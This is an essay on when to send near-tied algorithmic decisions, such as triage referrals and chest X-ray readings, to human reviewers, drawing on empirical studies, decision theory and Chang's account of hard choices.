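The emergency doctors could examine and question their patients, but a specialist reading referral letters usually has the same text as the algorithm, so any advantage has to come from reading it better. Radiologists looking at X-rays are in a similar position.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares how well three radiologists and eight leading algorithms from a public competition detected a partly or completely collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. On average, the radiologists and algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), so their answers could not separate the patients in that group who had one from those who didn't.

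The three radiologists could separate these cases to some extent. They correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group whose lungs had not collapsed, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of those whose lungs had. Their sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, was about 0.27, 0.20 and 0.12. The best score was more than twice the worst, so the value of a handoff could depend heavily on who was on duty.

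These X-rays are an imperfect stand-in for near ties. The comparison used only the algorithms' yes-or-no answers, and two X-rays that both got a "yes" may have had very different underlying scores. The correct answers came from other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share would count as knowledge. The useful information was also in the image, so a better algorithm could learn to use it.

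The same work includes a non-medical example, in which people guessed from photographs whether teams who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle had succeeded. The best group of guessers was right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2% of the time. But among photographs to which the algorithm gave similar predictions, people's guesses helped to predict which teams had succeeded. The algorithm used 33 features, such as the number of people in the picture, while the guessers saw the whole photograph.

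### Paired comparisons of emergency patients

Another way to study close cases is to show a judge two patients and ask which is more urgent. Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024), in *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, gave an early version of GPT-4 the written histories of 10,000 pairs of adults from an emergency department in San Francisco. Staff had assigned each patient one of five triage levels, and the correct answer was the patient with the more urgent level. The pairs were spread evenly across the ten possible combinations of two different levels.

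GPT-4 chose correctly in 89% of pairs. The figure fell to 83% when the researchers weighted the results to match the hospital's actual patient mix. Accuracy depended strongly on how far apart the two patients' urgency levels were. It was close to 100% for immediate against non-urgent patients but averaged a little under 80% for neighbouring levels.

Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, repeated the exercise with 114,052 pairs of children and GPT-5-mini, a smaller but newer model. The model was 73% accurate overall. Half the pairs had one urgent and one less urgent child. When the researchers removed every pair from neighbouring levels, accuracy rose to 87%.

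| Neighbouring levels | Adults, GPT-4 | Children, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and emergent | 86% | 61% |
| Emergent and urgent | 75% | 78% |
| Urgent and less urgent | 85% | 65% |
| Less urgent and non-urgent | 68% | 70% |

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* found the same pattern in messages that patients sent to their doctors. Its most accurate model for real messages correctly ranked 92% of pairs that were at least four levels apart on a six-level scale, compared with 72% of pairs less than two levels apart.

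Some of this fall in accuracy probably comes from errors in the reference answers. If nurses sometimes put a patient one level too high or too low, the reference answer will often be wrong for pairs of patients at neighbouring levels but almost never for pairs at distant levels. Even a perfect judge would then seem to do worse on close pairs. In the adult study, staff had also measured pulse, blood pressure and other vital signs before choosing a level, while GPT-4 saw only the written history.

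People did not clearly outperform the models. A doctor with two years of postgraduate training judged 500 of the adult pairs using the same histories and was right on 86%, compared with 88% for GPT-4. A senior emergency doctor judged 50 of these pairs and agreed with the first doctor on 90%. These percentages include many easy pairs.

Narang and colleagues also checked the judgements against what later happened to the children. When the hospital admitted one child in a pair and sent the other home, the staff's triage levels had put the admitted child first 91% of the time and the model 85%. For time in intensive care and death within 30 days, the model did at least as well as the staff.

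None of these tests covers the closest ties. Neither emergency study included pairs of patients at the same level, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the best answer for such a pair may be "neither patient". The message study used only pairs in which one patient was clearly more urgent. This makes sense for scoring a model, which requires right answers, but it excludes many of the cases that a clinic would send to a reviewer.

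### How consistently experts decide close cases

If a specialist reading the same two letters would choose one patient on Monday and the other on Friday, the choice adds little beyond chance. Specialists may also disagree with each other, especially when two levels of urgency are both defensible, as they were for some of Roberts's referrals.

Pokharel and colleagues describe two ways to measure consistency. They applied both to language models, but one began as a test of human judges. It counts cycles, or circular answers like those about Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose the clinic's specialist compares the eight letters in the band two at a time. That makes 28 comparisons and 56 groups of three patients, of which at most 20 can be cycles. The coefficient of consistency is

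1 − (number of cycles ÷ 20).

A specialist with no cycles scores 1. One who guesses will produce about 14 cycles and score about 0.3.

The second measure compares the rankings from two attempts. If the specialist ranks the eight letters again a month later, the clinic can count how many of the 28 pairs are still in the same order. A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Of the three models that Pokharel and colleagues tested on homelessness and emergency cases, Llama had the fewest cycles in all four datasets. Qwen was the most stable between attempts in all four but had the most cycles in three.

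Judgments are likely to be least consistent among near ties. In the standard mathematical model of paired comparisons, mistakes become more common as the gap between two items shrinks, and almost all cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) involve items that are close together. Pokharel and colleagues also cite research in which language models contradicted themselves more often when comparing items of similar quality. Specialists may show the same pattern, and tiredness could make them even less consistent.

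High scores on both measures would not prove that a specialist knew anything. A specialist who always chose the younger patient, for example, would be perfectly consistent, and Pokharel and colleagues warn that their measures can't detect a consistent bias.

### Nurses' discretion

Some emergency departments already let people overrule the triage level a computer suggests. Physician's Weekly reports on 229,744 patients for whom a computer suggested a level on a Canadian scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nurses changed the level for 19,566 of them (8.5%), usually to a more urgent one.

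The nurses' changes seem to have been informative. Patients whom the nurses put in levels 4 and 5 had fewer hospital admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than those whom the computer put there, as one would expect if the nurses had noticed some of the sicker patients in those levels and moved them up. But the nurses chose which cases to change, and they may have acted only when something was obviously wrong. In that case, these results are weak evidence of how they would do if the software sent them every near tie.

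Discretion may also help some groups of patients more than others. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) notes that, in observational studies, Black and Hispanic patients received less urgent triage levels than white patients with the same main complaint. This could be bias, but two people with chest pain can differ in how ill they are, and racism in access to health care can affect who comes to an emergency department and in what condition. Standardised cases avoid this problem by keeping the medical facts the same and varying only the patient's stated race or ethnicity.

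Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage*, used a similar method to study the effect of patients' sex. They trained four language models on real emergency department records, then changed only the patient's sex in the triage notes. The models rated female patients as less severely ill than male patients with identical conditions. The difference was larger for female nurses and for patients reporting more pain, and smaller for more experienced nurses. This is indirect evidence about nurses because the bias may have come from the models rather than from the nurses' decisions they were trained on.

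Narang and colleagues cite earlier findings that staff tend to rate younger children as too urgent and older children as not urgent enough. GPT-5-mini favoured younger children even more than the staff did. In pairs of an infant and an adolescent, it chose correctly 89% of the time when the infant was sicker, but only 52% of the time when the adolescent was.

The near-tie rule gives the specialist the comparisons that even a small bias can reverse. Suppose the clinic's specialist unknowingly treats women as 2 points less urgent than they are. A woman who scores 90 would still come well ahead of a man who scores 60, but a woman who scores 71 would lose the last appointment to a man who scores 70, unless something else in the letters favoured her.

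Leaving near ties to the algorithm would not necessarily remove the bias, because an algorithm trained on past triage decisions can learn it, as Guerra-Adames and colleagues' models appear to have done. The clinic could check for the bias by recording which patients the specialist moves up and which of them prove urgent. If the men the specialist moves up prove urgent less often than the women, the specialist may be requiring stronger evidence for women.

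## What a person's judgement is worth

Even if the clinic's specialist can tell some near-tied patients apart, doing so may not be a good use of the specialist's time. Based on the scores alone, giving the last place to the 21st patient instead of the 20th lowers the chance that it goes to someone who needs it by only one percentage point.

The physicist Edward Fredkin pointed out that as two options become more alike in appeal, choosing between them becomes harder but matters less. People may therefore spend the most time on their least important decisions, which is known as Fredkin's paradox. A clinic that adopts the near-tie rule seems to be allocating people's time this way on purpose.

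If the clinic matches the time it spends on each choice to what is at stake, it must also spend time working out the stakes and deciding how long to spend on that. It can avoid this regress by setting a rule once and applying it every week, but to set the rule it needs to know what a review is worth at each size of gap.

### The value of review

The paradox holds if nobody can learn anything more about the two patients. But the one-point gap is only the clinic's best estimate before the specialist reads the letters. The new estimate might be that the 20th patient leads by 6 points, in which case nothing changes, or trails by 4, in which case the clinic gains 4 points by switching.

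Let *d* be the estimated gap before the review. Suppose the reviewer's opinion shifts that estimate by an amount that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The mean is 0 because a clinic that expected the opinion to favour one patient should already have moved its estimate that way. If the gap stays above zero after the shift, the clinic keeps the order and gains nothing. If the gap falls below zero, the clinic reverses the order and gains the size of the new gap. Averaged over all possible shifts, this gives

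value of review = *s* × φ(*d*/*s*) − *d* × Q(*d*/*s*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *d*/*s* and Q is the share of the curve beyond that point. Q is also the probability that the review reverses the order. With *s* = 4 points, the results are:

| Gap before review (points) | Chance that review reverses the order | Value of review (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.15 |
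| 2 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 4 | 16% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 2% | 0.03 |

The answer to Fredkin's paradox is that the choice between nearly tied cases matters little given what the clinic already knows, but new information is most likely to change that choice. At a gap of 8 points, the specialist would almost always confirm the algorithm's order.

These gains are small, though, because *s* = 4 describes a weak reviewer. A value of 1.60 means that 100 reviews of exact ties would give only one or two more urgent appointments to patients who needed them. When both patients score 70, a reviewer would produce about the same gain by picking the right patient in just 54% of the pairs where exactly one is urgent. A reviewer who was right in 60% of those pairs would produce a gain of 4.2 points, and one who was always right would produce 21. The choice of reviewer can therefore matter more than whether the gap is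 0 or 2 points.

*s* measures how far the clinic *should* move its estimate in response to a reviewer's opinion, given how well the reviewer's past opinions matched what happened to patients, so a confident reviewer doesn't necessarily have a large *s*. If the opinions are pure noise, *s* is 0 and the review is worth nothing at any gap. A clinic that followed such a reviewer anyway would reverse about half of its orders for no reason and lose *d*/2 points per review on average. That is half a point when the gap is 1 point and 4 points when the gap is 8, so restricting reviewers to near ties also limits the damage from bad reviewers.

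By the same formula, a clinic that chose pairs by gap alone could send the specialist the wrong letters. Suppose two letters are so short that the specialist can add little to the scores, so *s* is 2, and the gap between the patients is 1 point. In another pair, one patient has a rare disease that the specialist knows well but the algorithm has had few examples of, so *s* is 12, and the gap is 6 points. The chance of a reversal is 31% in both pairs, but the review is worth 0.40 points in the first pair and 2.37 in the second, because reversals in the second correct larger mistakes.

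### Which cut-off to measure from

The clinic should judge how close a single case is to a tie by comparing its predicted probability with a cut-off based on how harmful each kind of error is, not with 50%. If a missed case is five times as harmful as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 1/6.

With that cut-off, a patient at 50% is far from a near tie. To change the decision, the reviewer's opinion would have to bring the estimate below 17%, which means lowering the odds from 1:1 to less than 1:5. It could do that only if reviewers were more than five times as likely to give that opinion about a healthy patient as about a sick one. For a patient at 20%, whose odds are 1:4, they would need to be only slightly more than 1.25 times as likely.

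Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, built a measure of the value of review around this point. They call it boundary regret:

boundary regret = expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the algorithm's action,

with both rewards calculated after the reviewer has given an opinion. It is zero whenever the opinion leaves the best action unchanged, even if the opinion greatly improves the estimate.

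For example, suppose an algorithm puts a patient's chance of disease at 10%. Treating a sick patient earns a reward of 5, clearing a healthy one earns 1, and errors earn nothing. Clearing the patient is worth 0.9 on average and treating is worth 0.5, so the algorithm clears the patient. A radiologist reports disease in 20% of such cases, and that report raises the chance to 30%. Treating is then worth 1.5 and clearing 0.7, so the boundary regret is 0.8. In the other 80% of cases, the chance falls to 5%, so clearing is still better and the boundary regret is 0. Before anyone asks the radiologist, the expected boundary regret is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

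Shah and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that expected boundary regret equals the value of consulting the person whenever there are finitely many actions and everyone updates their estimates correctly. They describe the result as a form of a classical identity about the value of information. The formula with *d* and *s* is the special case with two actions and normally distributed shifts.

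### A comparison on chest X-rays

The researchers then compared ways of choosing cases for review. They used 500 chest X-rays, an existing algorithm and five radiologists' readings for five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. For each of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, they treated the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer. They calibrated the algorithm on 30% of the images and compared the methods on the other 350 or so.

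Each method could send the radiologist a fixed share of the images. A statistical model then combined the radiologist's yes or no with the algorithm's probability, and the system took whichever action was better on the combined estimate. The researchers repeated this with three sets of rewards. In the first, both errors were equally bad (a cut-off of 1/2). In the second, a missed case was five times as bad as a false alarm (1/6), and in the third, a false alarm was five times as bad as a missed case (5/6).

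The table gives the average gain in reward per image, compared with no review, when the radiologist could read 20% of the images. "Model uncertainty" means choosing the images whose predicted probability is closest to 50%, regardless of the costs. "Residual expertise" means choosing the images where the radiologist's answer should improve the prediction most.

| How the system chose images | Cut-off 1/2 | Cut-off 1/6 | Cut-off 5/6 |
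|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.1638 | 0.1914 | 0.0025 |
| Closeness to the cut-off | 0.1438 | 0.1889 | 0.0029 |
| Model uncertainty | 0.1438 | 0.1486 | 0.0000 |
| Residual expertise | 0.0915 | 0.1286 | 0.0000 |
| Chance | 0.0761 | 0.1089 | 0.0006 |

This supports the near-tie rule. Routing by closeness achieved 88% of the gain from boundary regret when errors were equally bad and 99% when misses were worse, without using any information about the radiologists. Model uncertainty matched closeness only at the 1/2 cut-off, where the two are the same.

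At the 5/6 cut-off, no method was worth much because the algorithm rarely gave probabilities that high. The radiologists knew just as much as before, but in 18 of the 25 combinations no answer from them would have changed the action on any image.

Residual expertise did little better than chance. Tests like those of Alur and colleagues can show that doctors know something an algorithm doesn't, but that knowledge may be about patients whose treatment is already settled. In an extreme case simulated by Shah and colleagues, the person's opinions improved predictions more than in any other condition, but they had no value because one safe action was best whatever the person said.

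Closeness did worse in a larger comparison with six versions of the algorithm and eight radiologists. At the 1/6 cut-off and the same 20% budget, it gained 0.1252, slightly less than model uncertainty (0.1276) and much less than boundary regret (0.1557). Its near-perfect result in the main comparison therefore depended partly on the algorithm.

The researchers chose images by boundary regret as if both errors were equally bad, then scored the results with misses counting five times as much. At the 20% budget, they picked none of the images that the correct weights would have picked. This mismatch removed about a third of the gain from review, leaving it only slightly above the gain from choosing images at random.

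These figures probably overstate the value of human review. When the radiologists read half the images at the 1/2 cut-off, accuracy rose by 33 percentage points, so the algorithm alone must have been wrong on at least about a third of the images. The answers counted as correct also came from other radiologists. Boundary regret, meanwhile, depends on good estimates. When the researchers multiplied or divided the algorithm's odds by about 2.7 in another simulation, roughly half of the cases in which review was worthless appeared worth reviewing.

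The X-ray system in this experiment used the radiologist's answer as evidence and could still override it. Under the near-tie rule, however, the reviewer's decision is final, so a reviewer who ignores the score can make the result worse.

### Routing by who errs less

If the reviewer's decision replaces the algorithm's, the clinic could send each case to whichever is likely to make the less serious error. Raghu and colleagues proposed an early version of this in 2019 for their photographs of the eye. For each image, they estimated the doctors' error and subtracted the algorithm's. The images with the largest differences went to the algorithm, and doctors read the rest. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, so having a doctor read those could not improve the result.

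Their simplest estimate of the algorithm's error was *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the probability the algorithm gave. This is largest when *m* is 1/2, so using it to choose images for the doctors comes close to a near-tie rule with a cut-off of 1/2. This method worked better than leaving every image to the algorithm, and predicting the doctors' and the algorithm's errors separately worked better still.

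Learning to defer develops the same idea by training a system to decide, case by case, whether to act or hand over, using data on how both parties perform. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out the usual objective. The system tries to minimise the sum of three things: the algorithm's losses on the cases it keeps, the expert's losses on the cases it hands over, and a cost *c* for each handover. For a fixed algorithm, the best policy is a version of Chow's rule, which goes back to work on rejection in 1970:

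hand over if (algorithm's expected loss − expert's expected loss) ≥ *c*.

Suppose the clinic's cut-off is 50 and both errors are equally bad. One patient scores 52, so the algorithm has a 48% chance of being wrong. The letter is vague, so the specialist would still be wrong 47% of the time. Another patient scores 80, so the algorithm has a 20% chance of being wrong. This patient's letter concerns a disease the specialist has studied for years and would misjudge only 8% of the time. If a reading is worth the specialist's time only when it lowers the chance of error by more than 5 percentage points, the clinic should send the specialist the patient who scored 80 and leave the near tie to the algorithm.

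If the objective leaves out the expert's losses, the problem becomes "learning to reject", in which the decision to hand over a case depends only on the algorithm's uncertainty. The near-tie rule is a simple form of this. It works well if the reviewer is about equally good at all cases, because the reviewer's advantage is then largest where the algorithm is weakest, but it works badly if the reviewer finds the same cases hard. Soen and colleagues want systems to defer when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. Their method trains only the handover rule and leaves the algorithm unchanged, so it would suit a clinic that had bought its algorithm and couldn't retrain it.

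Learning to defer requires a lot of data. Shah and colleagues included it in their comparison, training each system on 280 X-rays. At the 1/2 cut-off and the 20% budget, a simple version gained 0.0697, less than choosing images at random did. A version based on a small decision tree gained 0.1523, slightly more than closeness did. The researchers note that a flexible enough system with enough data could match the ranking by boundary regret. Learning to defer would be risky for a clinic with only a few hundred records, and closeness might be the better choice until the clinic had more.

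### How near-tie routing can do worse than either party

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a clinic can't safely combine the algorithm's probabilities with the specialist's just because both are calibrated. The clinic therefore still needs detailed records.

They considered every fixed rule that turns calibrated probabilities from two or more parties into a yes or no. They call a rule reliable if it is always at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party. They proved that every reliable rule essentially always follows the same party, except that it may follow another party who is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Taking a majority vote, averaging the probabilities, following the most confident party and using the near-tie rule are therefore not reliable in this sense.

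An example with 200 cases shows how this can happen. The cut-off is 1/2, and the band contains the 100 cases that the machine assigns a probability of 0.6.

| Group | Cases | Positive cases | Machine's probability | Person's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the band | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 6/13 |
| Outside the band, positive | 70 | 70 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Outside the band, negative | 30 | 0 | 0.7 | 6/13 |

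The machine and the person are both calibrated. Of the cases the machine puts at 0.6, 60% are positive, and of those it puts at 0.7, 70% are. The person gives a probability of 6/13, or about 46%, to 130 cases, and 60 of them, which is 6/13, are positive. All the cases the person puts at 1 are positive.

The machine's probabilities are all above 1/2, so it predicts yes every time and is right in 130 of the 200 cases, or 65%. The person answers yes to the 70 positives outside the band and no to everything else, and is right in 140 cases, or 70%. Under the near-tie rule, the person answers no to all 100 cases in the band and gets 40 right. The machine predicts yes for the 100 cases outside it and gets 70 right. The rule therefore gets 110 cases right, or 55%, which is worse than either the machine or the person alone.

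The rule fails because the person knows nothing useful about the near ties but would get every clear case right. If the clinic instead gave the band to the machine and the rest to the person, it would be right in 160 cases, or 80%. This can't be seen from either party's probabilities. The person's 46% is correct as an average over 130 cases, but it is too low for the cases in the band and too high for the 30 negatives outside it. A probability that is calibrated overall may be miscalibrated for the cases the other party finds difficult.

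The theorem concerns the worst case, and the example is contrived. Peng and colleagues showed that calibration alone can't guarantee that near-tie routing works, not that it usually fails. They identify two kinds of extra structure behind methods that do have guarantees, one of which is independence. For example, if jurors are each more likely right than wrong and make their errors independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single juror. The clinic can't count on independent errors, since the specialist and the algorithm read the same letters and may miss the same things.

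The other is data on how the person and the machine perform together, including which cases each gets right when the other is wrong. Learning to defer uses such data. A clinic that sends its specialist only near ties won't collect enough of it, because it never finds out what the specialist would have said about the clear cases. In the 200-case example, records from inside the band would show that the person was doing worse than the machine there, but not that the person could have corrected all 30 of the machine's errors outside it. To find that out, the clinic would also have to send the specialist some clear cases.

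The theorem's exception also suggests a different division of work, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. The guarantee holds only if the second party is certain, and 95% confidence isn't enough. But obvious mistakes do happen, and they can occur far from any cut-off.

### Scores that are wrong by a wide margin

The near-tie rule assumes that a large gap means the algorithm is probably right. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, worked out when that kind of assumption holds. Suppose a system acts only on cases above a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the cases it acts on if and only if there are no "inversion zones", ranges of confidence in which the system is right more often than it is at all higher levels combined. A clinic can look for such zones in past cases.

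Doku found that confidence worked well when doubt came from a shortage of data, in settings that included hospital triage, but poorly when conditions had changed since the data were collected. In a test on film ratings in which people's tastes shifted over time, confidence based on the number of past ratings produced as many reversals in accuracy as holding back cases at random. The clinic could face the same problem if a new treatment changed which patients needed to be seen quickly, because the algorithm's scores would still be based on thousands of cases from before the change.

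A score can also be far off because its designers chose the wrong target. Since 2018, the UK has offered many donated livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score, which combines 28 facts about the donor and the patient. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score is meant to measure how much longer a patient would live with a transplant than without one. But the designers had good data for only the first five years after the operation, so the score ignores survival beyond that.

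The benefit score works against younger patients because they are more likely than older patients to survive for some time without a transplant, and the score does not count the decades they might live after one. Among 1,808 patients assessed at Scotland's transplant unit, those aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over were equally ill by earlier measures of severity. The younger group had a median predicted survival of 861 days without a transplant and 1,573 days with one. For the older group, the figures were 263 and 1,599 days. The median benefit score was 706 for the younger patients and 1,317 for the older ones.

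With a difference that large, a younger patient would often be a clear case. A doctor who reviewed only near ties at the top of the list would compare patients whom the score already favoured and might never see those it had ranked too low. A patients' group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, before the scheme began. According to the Financial Times investigation that Narayanan and colleagues discuss, doctors could not override the score and patients could not appeal.

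Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saved more lives than the system it replaced, though they suspect this was because it judged need better or shared livers nationally. They quote a liver specialist who said patients under 45 could never score high enough for priority. A spokesperson for the transplant service called this kind of claim incorrect, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years and another 285 through other routes. The score can therefore seriously disadvantage younger patients without excluding them completely.

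The model also predicted that patients with cancer would survive longer without a transplant than similar patients without cancer, and for most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. A doctor would have found the original prediction absurd, but routing near-tied cases to doctors would not have brought it to their attention.

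Faulty data can have the same effect. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk reports. The county later discovered that a technical fault had been replacing some facts about families with zeros. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to see whether staff followed the wrong scores.

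Staff often didn't follow the tool when its score was wrong. They investigated 66% of the reports that it marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those that it marked by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Social workers then offered services to more than half of the families in the underscored reports they investigated, compared with 15% for the others, so the staff's suspicions seem to have been well founded. When a report that belonged in the mandatory group was scored more than 12 points too low, staff were just as likely to investigate it as one that the tool had marked correctly.

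A near-tie rule would have kept staff from catching most of these errors. A report that should have scored 18 but scored 5 is far from the cut-off, so no one would have looked at it. In Allegheny County, staff heard every call and could look up the family's records. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they couldn't separate the effects. Staff who had only ever worked with the score might catch fewer errors. Even the Allegheny staff investigated more than half of the reports the tool had marked by mistake.

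Such errors also change how much review is worth. With *s* = 4, reading the letter of a patient 20 points from the clinic's cut-off is worth almost nothing. But suppose that 2% of such scores contain a gross error, and that for those patients the specialist's opinion shifts the estimate with *s* = 30. Each letter is then worth about 0.09 points on average. The eight letters in the band are worth roughly 1 point each, so they should still come first. But if the 92 letters outside the band were all about 20 points from the cut-off, together they would be worth about 8 points, as much as the whole band. To gain those points, the specialist would have to read every letter, which is the work that the near-tie rule was meant to save.

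Letting people request a review when they already have reason to doubt a score would take fewer resources. In 2025, the draft recommendations from a review of the UK liver scheme included an appeals process, according to *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic liver disease. The draft also said that the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted factor. The charity added that patients would need to see and understand their scores before they could appeal. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by the end of that year the review was complete and the scheme's managers were preparing to implement its recommendations.

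## When the values at stake do not settle the order

A specialist who is no more accurate than the algorithm might still have a better right to decide. This claim is easiest to judge when the facts are certain. Suppose the clinic has one urgent appointment left, two patients want it, and the clinic knows exactly what treatment would do for each of them. Maria's arthritis has destroyed several of her joints, and she is in constant pain, which prompt treatment would ease a little. Tom fell ill last month and is in much less pain, but prompt treatment would spare him most of the damage Maria has suffered.

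Maria is in greater need, but Tom would benefit more. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, doubts that there is an objective answer to whether scarce health care should go to the worst off or to those who would gain most from it. If there isn't one, a more accurate algorithm would not help the clinic choose between them.

### The small-improvement argument

Many people would say that neither patient has the stronger claim. It is natural to conclude that the claims are equally strong, in which case the clinic could toss a coin. Chang rejects that conclusion in *Hard Choices* (2017) with the small-improvement argument. Applied to the clinic, it runs as follows:

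1. Neither Maria nor Tom has the stronger claim to the appointment.
2. If a new drug could ease Maria's pain slightly more, her claim would be stronger than it is now.
3. Even then, her claim would not be stronger than Tom's.
4. If the two claims were equal now, the new drug would put Maria ahead of Tom. By premise 3 it does not, so they are not equal.

Maria's claim is therefore neither stronger than Tom's, nor weaker, nor equal to it. Chang's own example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. You might think that neither tastes better, and still think so after someone adds whipped cream to the pie, even though the cream clearly improves it.

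The argument works only if every step compares the options in the same respect, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Here, the covering consideration is the strength of a patient's claim to the appointment. The conclusion would not follow if premise 1 were about need and premise 3 about benefit.

Premise 3 is the most open to doubt. Someone who thinks need and benefit trade off at an exact rate will say that if the claims really were tied, the slightest extra relief for Maria would make her claim the stronger one. Chang cites experimental work suggesting that people do make the kind of judgement the premise describes. That makes the premise more plausible, though people could be mistaken about how strong the two claims are.

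The argument rules out three relations but does not show which other relation holds. Chang's answer is parity. Two options are on a par when they differ in value but the difference favours neither. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. Parity typically arises between options that are very different in kind but "in the same neighbourhood" of value overall. A thimbleful of sorbet is not on a par with a large slice of pie, because the pie is plainly better. Likewise, if Tom had a sore thumb that would heal slightly faster with treatment, Maria should have the appointment.

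Parity does not carry over from one pair to the next. Maria with the new drug is on a par with Tom, and Tom is on a par with Maria without it, but Maria with the drug is not on a par with Maria without it. Near ties also fail to carry over, but measurement error does not explain the failure here because the clinic knows all the facts.

### What other explanations would allow

Philosophers disagree about why choices like this one are hard, and the clinic's options depend on who is right. The table sets out what Chang thinks each relation would permit, drawing on both *Hard Choices* and *Human in the Loop!*

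| How the two claims relate | What the clinic may do |
|---|---|
| One is stronger | Choose that patient |
| They are equally strong | Pick either patient |
| One is stronger, but nobody knows which | Select arbitrarily |
| It is vague which is stronger | Make the standard more precise, in either direction |
| They cannot be compared | Select arbitrarily, without guidance from reason |
| They are on a par | Commit to one patient, or drift into choosing one |

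**Ignorance.** Perhaps Maria's claim is stronger and nobody has worked out why. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests asking whether the choice would still be hard for someone who knew everything relevant, including how much each value matters. If it would, ignorance is not the explanation. Chang argues that ignorance does not explain some hard choices because the chooser is the final authority on the facts, such as which of two desserts tastes better to them, or whether a week of severe pain would be worse for them than a year of moderate headaches.

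A specialist has no such authority over the claims of two strangers. Chang replies that decisions need only practical certainty, the level of confidence that suits the stakes. You can be sure enough to carry on to work that you turned off the kitchen lights, but you would need to be much surer that you had not left a baby in the car. By the same standard, someone can be sure enough that two options are on a par. But Chang accepts that higher stakes make practical certainty harder to reach, and the stakes in triage are often high. A specialist who feels stuck between Maria and Tom may just need to think longer or ask a colleague.

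**Vagueness.** "Stronger claim" may lack a sharp boundary, as "bald" does. On one version of this view, the phrase can be made precise in several acceptable ways. Maria's claim is stronger on some and Tom's on others, and the phrase's meaning doesn't determine which to use. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) lists vagueness among the four main explanations of hard choices. Chang objects that if vagueness were the explanation, it would always be reasonable to settle the matter arbitrarily, and the choice would no longer be hard in the way it seems to be. A defender of vagueness can accept that result, and the objection has little force for someone who already thinks a coin toss would be fine for Maria and Tom.

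**Incomparability.** Lacking a common unit would not by itself make need and benefit impossible to compare. A lifetime's achievement is worth more than a slice of pie, though no unit measures both. Incomparability is the stronger claim that no relation of value holds between the options. Chang argues that if options in hard choices were incomparable, people could not reach reasoned decisions about them, as they often do. The philosopher Joseph Raz replies that wanting one of two incomparable options can make it reasonable to choose that one. Chang thinks this counts the want twice if it was already part of the comparison, and changes the question if it was not. Raz's reply would be a poor one in the clinic anyway, because a specialist's wanting to help Maria is no reason for Tom to wait.

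### Committing and drifting

In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the chooser's will, such as Maria's pain or Tom's prospects, from reasons the chooser creates. Chang holds that when given reasons leave two options on a par, a person can create a further reason by committing to some feature of one option. Someone torn between law and philosophy might commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. That excitement then counts for more in their choice, and philosophy can become the career they have most reason to pursue.

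Drifting is choosing without that commitment. A person might drift into law school because it is the easiest path or would please their parents. Chang considers drifting rational, since neither option goes against the given reasons, but thinks people who drift miss a chance to shape who they are. In the clinic, a specialist who decides to stand by the worst-off patient commits to Maria, while one who gives her the appointment because her letter was on top of the pile is drifting.

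Chang objects to settling a hard choice with a coin toss because it treats the options as interchangeable, and Maria and Tom are not interchangeable if they are on a par. This objection concerns only how the options relate to each other, so it does not rule out using a lottery for other reasons, such as saving time or the fairness of giving both patients a chance.

It is also hard to reconcile with the permission to drift. If the specialist may give Maria the appointment because her letter came first, it is hard to see what Tom loses when a coin decides instead. Villiger suggests that a person who only wants to drift could let an AI system act as the coin. The strongest reason for handing the case to a person is that a person can commit, but the near-tie rule does not ensure that a reviewer with eight letters to read will do so.

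### Machines that recognise hard choices

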